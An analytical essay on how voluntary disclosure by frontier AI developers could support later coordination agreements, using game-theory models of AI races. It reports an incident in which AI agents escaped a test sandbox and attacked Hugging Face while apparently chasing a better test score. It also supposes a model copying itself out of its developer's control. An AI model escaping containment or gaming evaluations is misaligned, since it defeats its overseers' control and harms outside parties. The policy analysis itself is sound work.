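# Voluntary disclosure by AI developers as groundwork for later agreements on frontier AI risks

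## The coordination problem and the case for disclosing early

A company that builds advanced AI models practices unilateral disclosure when it publishes facts about how it trains and uses them, before any rival has promised to do the same and without a law requiring it. Some of these facts are useful immediately. Publishing them could also make it easier, months or years later, for several companies to agree on a common limit or safety practice and to check that everyone keeps to it. In such a coordination agreement, each developer accepts a limit on condition that the others do too. The leading companies have not made one about the pace of their work, although many of their senior staff have asked for the means to do so.

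### How developers make and use models

Before training, a large language model is a program with a vast set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text and code, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right token more likely. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure strengthens behaviour that scored well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as the step that creates a model's abilities and the later stages as ways to bring out particular ones, though he grants that the distinction isn't always clear. He also thinks these abilities are hard to predict, so a developer may have a model for some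 time before it knows what the model can do.

A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, usually as a paid online service. It can also use the model internally, to write code or run experiments for its own researchers, before release or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment, and outsiders generally learn of it only when the developer tells them.

There is no official list of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Any such list would include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all three released new flagship models within a ten-day period that month, and the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same period. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 44 models from the three American companies and Meta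 in 2026 up to 18 November. These releases show how hard the companies compete for customers, but they don't include models the companies run only in-house.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Suppose two developers would each prefer that both spend three extra months testing a model before using it to build the next one. If only one waits, it loses customers and perhaps researchers to the other, and the world still gets a hastily tested model. So both go ahead without the extra testing. The same problem can arise with a safety practice that doesn't slow development, if it makes a model more expensive to run or slightly less capable.

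Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma and lists obstacles to a slowdown. Roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination so hard in practice when several of the people supposedly caught in the race are themselves warning of a huge and imminent risk. It does help that so few people are involved, since a handful of executives who share a fear can talk to each other, unlike a million drivers in a traffic jam. But two executives who both want a slowdown still have to agree on what to slow down, by how much, and how each would know that the other had done it.

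### The summer of 2026

The matter became urgent in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped the isolated test environment, roughly 95% of them running an internal research model, and that hundreds attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were apparently trying to score better on the test. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta …* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. OpenAI described the research model as a prototype it never meant to release, so a safety rule for public releases alone would not have covered it.

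OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. A week later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to back work with other countries on tools, both technical and political, that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development that AI itself carries out. Pacing here means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

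An early copy of the statement has 1,171 names, and the count soon passed 1,200. Pachocki signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, who compared the names with LinkedIn staff numbers and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers are rough, but the signatories were clearly a small minority of the workforce, though a far larger share of the best-known people signed. Mowshowitz also noted the conspicuous absence of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

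The signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wanted only to make sure that the option exists. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed on the grounds that a plan is better than a panicked response. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* drew attention to Achiam and Sawyer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, had the opposite complaint: the wording played down the danger, and "oversight" was no answer to machines that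 improve themselves. The signatories agreed on little more than that someone should prepare the means to slow down.

Even thin agreement could matter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. A belief is common knowledge when each person holds it, knows that the others hold it, knows that they know this of each other, and so on. A research director who privately favours a limit may keep quiet if she thinks her counterparts would laugh at it, and a public list of names removes that doubt. Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

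A list of names makes only opinions common knowledge, though, and a rival can't learn from it what any of these companies is doing. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signatory, wanted to begin with stronger transparency inside the United States about frontier training, internal deployment, the pace of progress, and risks and safeguards. He thought an international race also calls for commitments that each side can verify.

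### What negotiators need beforehand

To agree on a limit, parties need facts they all accept, terms they all use in the same sense, and a record of earlier values to compare the limit with. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates these needs. It proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then shift some of that power away from research that raises capabilities. Its hypothetical company spends 64% of its computing power on such research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. By the paper's rough estimate, capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. But that cap would be a drastic cut for a company now at 64% and a mild one for a company at 20%, and outsiders do not know which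 figure is closer to the truth. It is also unclear whether an experiment that makes a model cheaper to serve counts as capabilities research, which the parties would have to settle before they could negotiate the size of the cap.

One company can supply part of this by itself. Pachocki's post is the clearest recent case, because with it OpenAI published a measurement that developers normally guard. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average surprise of a model at the text in front of it:

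$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.99 corresponds to an average uncertainty equal to that of a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8.

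Outsiders used the series within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to it and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI had published only the scores of this year's models, nobody outside the company could have seen that the pace had changed.

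OpenAI could release four years of history in one afternoon because it could score its old models on a current test, which a sceptic might take as an argument against starting early. Conduct, however, has to be recorded as it happens. If a company did not log which of its staff and systems used an unreleased model last spring, or how much research work AI agents did that month, it cannot measure that later. A company that first defines its terms during a dispute will also look as though it chose them to suit itself. These seem to be the better reasons for starting before a crisis, and they apply more strongly to the use of models than to their training scores.

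A single company cannot provide a comparison between labs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that no other lab's log-perplexity figures were available, and that scores may not compare well between labs that train on different data and tokenize text differently. OpenAI's test text also comes from its private code, so a rival cannot simply run its model on the same test. The disclosure gave other developers a possible shared measure, which they can choose whether to adopt.

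### Unilateral, private, mandatory and conditional disclosure

Developers were discussing openness as a way to create trust well before 2026. OpenAI suggested in a post on safety cooperation that companies could build trust in each other by being more open about what they spend on safety and by publicly committing to a high standard. Companies can become more open in several ways, which have different consequences for a later agreement.

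A company that discloses unilaterally makes the decision alone, and everyone, including its competitors, can read the result. Pachocki acknowledged that rivals now have a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. In his post, he also proposed that developers adopt common limits and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027*. That would be a coordination agreement, but the published scores remain useful to readers even if every rival rejects it.

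Private sharing sends information to chosen recipients. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favours channels that quickly bring actionable information to the right actors. Private sharing suits details that would help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard. It is much less useful for an agreement that outsiders are supposed to trust, because companies and governments outside the channel don't receive any information they could compare.

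Mandatory reporting comes from a statute or a regulator. Its great advantage is that it covers developers who are reluctant to disclose, but it has to wait for a legislature. A practice that starts as voluntary can later become mandatory. For example, Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation to include them.

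A company that makes a conditional offer ("we will if you will") avoids being the only one exposed, but if every company waits for the others, none will act. *Coordinated Pausing* applies the conditional idea to conduct, proposing that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, notify one another when a model fails, and pause together. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that agreements between competitors to slow development can look like restraints on output under US antitrust law. A company can, however, publish its own figures without its rivals' consent.

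Real pledges mix these types. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage risk. They made exceptions for anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. The promise is therefore joint and covers both public and private disclosure, but its exceptions are broad enough that two companies could publish very different amounts and both claim to honour it.

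### Facts about training and facts about deployment

Facts about training describe how a model was made, such as how much computing power a training run used, the log-perplexity at the end of it, what the graders rewarded during reinforcement learning, and whether the design lets the model reason in readable text or in internal numbers that nobody can read directly. Facts about deployment describe how the model is used, including who has access to it, how long the company used it before release, what safeguards surround it, and how much of the company's own research it carries out.

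Under this division, the Hugging Face breach belongs with deployment, even though no customer used the main model involved, because the agents were already running on the company's machines and acting on the world. Other facts fall into both categories, such as a breakdown of how a company uses its computing power. When a model does research in-house, its deployment is also part of training its successor.

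The amount of computing power used in a finished training run does not change, so a developer can publish it once. Access and in-house use change from week to week, so a single figure for either quickly goes out of date. For these figures to be useful in a later agreement, a developer would have to publish them on a schedule and keep the definitions the same in each report.

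## How a disclosure made now can change a later agreement

A company that publishes a fact about its conduct can affect a later coordination agreement in several ways. Rivals may change their expectations of what the company will do, and each may learn that the others have changed theirs. The published figure becomes a baseline against which everyone can measure later changes, and negotiators can reuse its definition. If the company keeps publishing, others would also notice sooner if it broke an agreement. A few simple game-theory models show how strong these effects must be to change what a developer does, and some cases in which disclosure makes matters worse.

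### What each developer expects of the other

Suppose two developers each choose between racing and restraint, meaning keeping to some limit or safety practice. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Neither developer wants to take advantage of a restrained rival, because 4 is better than 3. Each would race only out of fear that the other will. If a developer thinks its rival will restrain with probability $p$, it expects $4p$ from restraint and $3p+2(1-p)$, or $2+p$, from racing. Restraint is therefore worthwhile when

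$$4p \ge 2+p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A developer that puts the chance at one half expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If its rival reasons the same way, both get 2, although both would have preferred the outcome worth 4.

Bayes' rule tells us how much evidence would move that developer from 1/2 to 2/3. In the form that uses odds, for a piece of evidence $E$:

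$$\frac{P(\text{restrain}\mid E)}{P(\text{race}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{restrain})}{P(\text{race})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{restrain})}{P(E\mid \text{race})}$$

A probability of 1/2 means odds of 1 to 1, and 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1. Evidence that moves a rival from the first estimate to the second must therefore be twice as likely to come from a company that will restrain itself as from one that will race. Suppose 60% of restrained companies would publish a monthly log of who used their unreleased models, but only 30% of racing companies would, because the log might reveal that they are racing. A company that publishes the log then raises its rival's estimate that it will restrain itself to 2/3, and one that stays silent lowers it.

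A statement that the company takes safety seriously has no such effect, because both kinds of company would make it. A racing company has a particular reason to make it, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival believes the statement and holds back. A more suspicious rival needs much stronger evidence. If it starts with a 1/4 probability that the company is restrained, a restrained company has to be six times as likely as a racing one to produce the evidence. Several weaker disclosures can add up to that, but only if they are reasonably independent, which five reports edited by the same communications office probably aren't.

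Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out the general version. By cooperation they mean that a company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, while it goes on competing in everything else. Write $a$ for the payoff when both cooperate, $b$ for cooperating alone, $c$ for defecting alone and $d$ for mutual defection. Cooperation is then rational when

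$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b \;>\; p\,c+(1-p)\,d.$$

Trust, the $p$ in this formula, is one of five factors that favor cooperation. The other four are a larger shared gain when every company cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse outcome when every company defects.

A company choosing what to disclose can therefore try to change a rival's payoffs as well as its trust. If the payoff for restraint alone rises from 0 to 1 in the table above, the required probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the hesitant developer no longer needs evidence about its rival's character. A company that has used a safeguard for a year could publish how much the safeguard slowed its work and how much money it cost. If both amounts were small, rivals learn that they would lose little by adopting it alone. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs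 cooperation on safety* (2019) gives an extreme case from electronics, where European law required lead-free solder. A manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that didn't, because the other couldn't sell in Europe.

Askell and colleagues recommend that companies take turns disclosing a little at a time. A company that discloses a little and waits for a rival to do the same risks less at each step than one that reveals everything at once, and the rival gains less by not reciprocating. They do not recommend full transparency, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability.

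### Knowing that the others know

Developer A's log changes what developer B expects of A, but that isn't enough to make A hold back, because A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose B believes the log and would hold back, but A suspects that B dismissed it as public relations. A still expects B to race, so A races too. If B guesses that A will race for this reason, B also races, even though it believed the log.

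Publication helps because each developer knows that the others have had the chance to read the same figures. A published record of conduct could therefore make developers' behaviour common knowledge, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* did for the signatories' opinions, provided that readers also agree on what the record means. If company B's engineers think that company A's log leaves out the systems that matter, and A doesn't know they think so, the companies lack common knowledge of A's conduct even though the log is public.

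A company can partly address this by also publishing how it would respond to other companies. If A announces that it will keep a practice as long as B does, and names the report B could use to show this, B knows what it has to do and A can tell whether B has done it. This is more useful than a general promise, though nobody will know whether A would follow through until the commitment is tested.

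### Starting values and shared terms

Suppose a company reports the share of its research that AI agents carry out, and the figure stays between 24% and 28% for a year. Those readings would show how much the figure normally varies, so a reading of 35% in the month after an agreement would stand out, as this year's acceleration did in OpenAI's log-perplexity scores.

Negotiators often set limits relative to past levels, say 20% below last year's figure. A company that expects such a formula has a reason to abuse disclosure by reporting a high starting value. Records from before anyone was discussing the limit are less suspect. But a company that cut back early and published the low figure could have to cut again from there. Developers will be warier of publishing baselines unless an eventual agreement gives some credit for early restraint.

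Shared definitions require less trust. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests that put language models into strategic dilemmas, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game, in which the parties mostly need to make the same choice. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that an agreement in a coordination game needs no monitoring once the parties have reached it, because a party that breaks it also hurts itself. For example, a maker of USB connectors gains nothing by changing the shape of the plug.

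A company that wants others to understand its reports has good reason to use the agreed definition of "capabilities research", much as a manufacturer has good reason to use a standard plug. But it may also have a strong incentive to report a false number under that heading, so the number still needs checking. Companies may also disagree about the definition, since one that spends heavily on making its models cheaper to serve won't want that work to count.

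Starting early is an advantage. Center on Long-Term Risk argues that people agree more easily on an arrangement while they don't yet know whom it will favour. Its essay is about preventing conflict between future AI systems, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. The essay also observes that a party that can see what the other has settled on will usually adapt to it, since a second-best standard is better than none. If a developer publishes a sensible definition first, others may therefore adopt it for convenience. But the developer may have picked the definition that suits it best, and rivals who notice could refuse to follow. In a close race, companies may not have time to adapt, because each locks in its choice before it sees the other's.

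Vague thresholds also make cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avert a climate disaster. When the players didn't know where the tipping point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Developers can't publish the true danger threshold of an AI model, because nobody knows it, but they can publish the level at which they would act. This at least removes the uncertainty about when other developers would act.

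### How long a breach can stay hidden

Sometimes a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't resolve it in a single round, because even a developer certain that its rival would hold back would still race. Cooperation becomes possible if the companies face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened earlier.

Let $T$ be the monthly payoff of a developer that races while its rival keeps to the agreement (the temptation), $R$ the payoff when both keep to it, and $P$ the payoff when both race. The discount factor $d$ is the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. A breach stays hidden for $k$ months, and then the rival races for good. A developer that keeps its word earns $R$ every month, which is worth $R/(1-d)$ today. A cheat earns $T$ for $k$ months and $P$ ever after, which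 is worth

$$\frac{T(1-d^{k})+P\,d^{k}}{1-d}.$$

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

$$d^{k}\;\ge\;\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

If $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $d=0.9$, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since $0.9^6$ is about 0.53 and $0.9^7$ about 0.48, cooperation survives a lag of six months but not seven.

Regular disclosure changes $k$. Suppose that a company needs two months to compile a report, that its reports are accurate, and that rivals have no other source. With quarterly reports, rivals learn of a breach on the first day of a quarter after five months. With half-yearly reports, they can take eight months to learn of it, and the agreement fails, although nothing else about the companies has changed.

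The exact limit depends heavily on the other numbers. A company with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 is very impatient and values a payoff one year away at only 28% of its face value. At 0.95, cooperation survives a lag of up to thirteen months. If the temptation rises from 5 to 9, the longest tolerable lag at 0.9 is only two months. The calculation shows that a larger temptation calls for faster detection, but it can't determine how often AI companies should publish, because nobody has measured these quantities for them.

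Faster detection also reduces the amount of trust a developer needs. Askell and colleagues remark that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, because the prospect of reciprocity raises the value of cooperation and the threat of retaliation lowers the value of betrayal. The effect is easy to compute here. Suppose that restraint alone earns 0 a month, and that the rival is one of two kinds: it either restrains itself until it detects a breach, or it always races. A developer then needs the following confidence that it faces the cooperative kind before restraint is worth trying:

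| Months before either side detects racing | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 6 | 79% |
| 7 | No level of confidence is enough |

A developer risks very little by trying to cooperate if it can find out within a month that it has misjudged its rival. If finding out takes six months, it has to be nearly as sure of the rival as people usually are of a business partner. Two companies with a poor opinion of each other could therefore still sustain an agreement if each sees the other's conduct quickly. Agreement is harder when conduct is difficult to monitor, and Askell and colleagues note that some parties to the debate on autonomous weapons have given that difficulty as a reason not to accept strict rules.

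### What the repeated game leaves out

The most serious omission is the possibility that one developer gains a lead that permanently ends the competition. The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if retaliation would still hurt the cheater. In the calculation with a six-month lag, honesty is worth 30 in total and cheating about 28.7. Suppose there were also a prize with a present value of 100, such as control of a market that no rival could ever enter again. Cheating would then pay if six months of hidden racing raised the chance of winning that prize by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

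A rival that discovers unsafe development late may also be unable to catch up. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play simplified AI races, uses a contest in which safe development advances a company by 1 unit a round and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also has the higher payoff in every round. Starting with the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average, and there is a prize at the end. A company that developed unsafely for six rounds before anyone noticed would be three units ahead. If its rival then switched to unsafe development, it would keep pace but never close the gap.

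Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round, giving developers less reason to cooperate. They also describe the opposite, a race with no finishing line, in which companies compete to stay ahead and latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers. A repeated game describes that race fairly well. But if AI systems soon take over most AI research, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear, the repeated game may not fit for much longer, and even a one-month lag could be too long.

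The model also assumes, unrealistically, that a breach is always discovered after $k$ months and that honest companies are never suspected. In practice, a company might misread a rival's report, or a rival might break a rule by mistake. A policy of racing forever after a single offence would then destroy a good agreement. Some forgiveness helps, but a company that forgives too readily invites small violations. Companies also can only punish breaches they can recognise. If an agreement requires "adequate" safety testing, it may be unclear whether a company has complied.

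### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The argument so far favours openness, but an older line of work points the other way. It starts from the fact that information can have negative value when people act strategically. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who drew attention to this in 1960.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c-s$, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to the losers, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams, and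 a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level of up to $\Delta/e$ (capped at 1), where $\Delta$ is its margin over the runner-up and $e$ is the enmity between teams. Above that level, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. A leader with a wide margin can be perfectly safe, but with a margin of 0.1 and maximal enmity, its safety is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

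If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams feel fairly secure and take precautions, and only weak teams gamble. A weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which becomes unlikely as the range of capabilities grows. Public capabilities create danger when the top two teams are closely matched, which happens much more often. For two teams with $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, the paper's formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 33% when they are private. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, the chance is zero, because each has as much to lose as to gain from a gamble.

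In Armstrong and colleagues' model, public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is lower and precautions set a team back a lot relative to differences in skill. With $e=0.5$ and $\mu=1$, the same formulas give a 42% risk of disaster with public information and 56% with private.

The model assumes that the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this for two rival states. Their probability that state $i$ beats state $j$ is

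$$\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i}+e^{m k_j}},$$

where $k$ is capability minus safety, as before, $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms, and $m$ measures how decisive the race is. At $m=0$ the winner is a matter of pure chance. As $m$ grows without limit, the formula turns into the rule that the highest score wins.

In the model, revealing how close the states are has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees little point in gambling, but states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety. Public information is therefore riskier than private information in more decisive races and safer in less decisive ones. In the plotted example, the switch happens at about $m=6$, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. The older result is one extreme of this range.

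Secrecy is dangerous when laggards don't know that they have no chance, or when leaders mistake themselves for laggards. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the 1950s missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this buildup. But disclosure can also intensify a race by revealing that rivals are close. Their example is the launch of Sputnik, which showed the Americans how close the Soviet Union was and set off the space race. They picked one historical case for each combination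 of gap and secrecy, so the cases illustrate the model but don't really test it.

It isn't clear where frontier AI belongs on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with the final stage of a race and with technologies that improve on an existing design. Today's large language models arguably fit that description. But the leading companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and Pachocki's remark that capabilities are hard to predict suggests that luck still plays a part. Emery-Xu and colleagues also take what the parties know as given in their model, and they list voluntary disclosure and the possibility of agreements as topics for later research.

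### Safety practice and relative position

In both racing models, the information that can do harm is about capability. Developers in these models can't observe how careful their rivals are or make promises about how careful they will be. The assurance game and the repeated game are about this kind of conduct. The case for openness is therefore much stronger for a developer's safety practices than for how close it is to the lead.

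The racing model shows why. Take two developers with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability gap of 0.1, in a race where the highest score always wins. Without an agreement, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the expected payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the laggard. If both commit to full safety, the leader still wins and the payoffs rise to 1 and 0.5. So although a close race looks dangerous, both developers would gain greatly from an agreement. But if the laggard secretly lowers its safety to just under 0.9, it wins the race and gets almost 0.9 instead of 0.5. The leader can guard against this fairly small lapse only if it can see the laggard's safety practices in some detail.

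Some experimental evidence supports the benefit of visible intentions, although it comes from a very artificial setting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports experiments with small programs that played games on behalf of others and had partial information about their opponents' code. The more the programs could find out about one another's strategies, the more they cooperated. The paper also calls this effect collusion, with good reason, since companies that can read each other's pricing strategies might cooperate at their customers' expense. Results from toy programs can't be applied directly to companies, but the experiments isolate the variable that matters here, knowledge of how the other side will act.

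Negotiations can't entirely avoid the question of who is ahead. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for certain sizes of gap between the two. The parties therefore need to know who is behind and by roughly how much. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a laggard's behaviour depends on its hostility to the leader and on its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy, which their model sometimes favours, can interfere with the trust that agreements require. Developers could address both concerns by telling a mediator or an auditor how advanced they are and publishing only how they behave.

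By this standard, OpenAI's log-perplexity series was a mixed disclosure, because it offered a common measure but also revealed the company's position in the race. The harm is probably limited for models already on sale, because rivals can test those themselves and know that the race is close. Rivals would learn more from a score for an unreleased model. Disclosing the share of research that AI systems carry out is also mixed, because the figure shows how a company uses and oversees its models but also gives some indication of how fast the company will advance. If companies published such figures after a delay, rivals would learn less about the current state of the race, but a breach of an agreement would take longer to detect.

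### What an agreement would need to know

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out a concrete scheme in five steps, each of which depends on facts that the parties must know or agree on. One developer could publish many of these facts by itself.

| Step | What the parties need to know or settle | What one developer could publish beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for dangerous capabilities | Which models count, which tests apply and who runs them | Its tests, the results and the exact version it tested |
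| Pause after a failed test | Which result counts as a failure and which work stops | Its own threshold and the work it would stop |
| Notify other developers, who pause too | Who sends the notice, how soon, and which other models are similar enough to stop | How quickly it reported past failures, and which of its models share a design |
| Investigate | Whether the developer has contained the model and which precautions are adequate | Its containment plan and a record of who can use the model |
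| Resume | How much safety is enough and who decides | Its criteria and the person or body that decides |

Alaga and Schuett don't say which test result should trigger a pause. A threshold set too low would stop work constantly, and one set too high would miss dangerous models. They also don't define when two models are similar, though they suggest that design, size, training data and computing power might all count. Both questions are hard, but they would be easier to answer if several developers had published test results over some years.

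The list of work to stop covers further training, public release, access to similar models already in use and publication of related research. It does not expressly include the company's own use of the model, although under the scheme the developer should contain a model that has failed. This omission matters more now than it did in 2023. After the Hugging Face breach, a pausing agreement would have to cover internal use explicitly, and the parties would need to know how each company uses its unreleased models.

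The scheme also creates new reasons to mislead. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold up its competitors, and one that is behind might do the same to catch up. A developer could train its model to pass the tests while it remained dangerous. It could also release a different version from the one tested. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators examined differed from the one OpenAI released. Developers might also keep improving their algorithms during a pause, so that capabilities would jump when it ended. To rule these out, the parties would need to know which version evaluators tested, how the tests relate to the training data, and what the research staff did during the pause.

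The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who learns that a model has failed a test. If pausing is voluntary, developers publish their results and the public puts pressure on them. Under a contract, the developers monitor one another. A shared auditor could test everyone's models and report only that a model had failed. Under a law, a regulator would learn of failures. Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least because nobody enforces it, but consider it the easiest to start with. They find the shared auditor particularly promising.

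Mengesha also considers what each organisation would do after something has gone wrong, which tests don't show. Developers' safety policies mostly describe how to prevent harm. In a crisis, he argues, companies and governments would be discussing their responses for the first time, without knowing how the others reason. Some cases would not fit any existing category. For instance, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but then fail to improve itself, and nobody would know how alarmed to be.

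He proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans that state what would trigger a response, what they would do and which resources they have set aside. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format so that readers could compare them. To discourage empty promises, an organisation might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act. Some details could stay confidential. He takes the idea partly from nuclear authorities, which use a common scale to classify incidents, and from international health rules, which set deadlines for reporting outbreaks.

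A developer can publish its own plan today without waiting for the registry, but the plan's content matters. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This conditional plan is clear, but rivals learn from it that one company's lapse could weaken another's precautions. Companies may also prefer to stay vague, since a precise commitment limits their managers and weakens their bargaining position.

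Mengesha identifies performative compliance as a weakness of his registry, meaning that organisations file detailed plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Such a plan is no better evidence than a general statement about safety, because a company racing its competitors could file one just as easily. His minimal version of the registry therefore includes regular exercises in which participants act out the scenarios. A developer could also rehearse its plan alone and publish how long it took to cut off access to the model, notify the other participants and stop the training run.

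## Which facts cost a developer little to disclose

A rival that reads the log of a company's emergency drill can learn how quickly the company can shut down a model, but nothing about how to build one. The rival could learn a great deal about building models from the company's training recipe, but almost nothing about how the company would behave under an agreement. Most facts fall somewhere between these two examples, so a developer needs a way to sort them before deciding what to publish.

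### Five questions to ask of a fact

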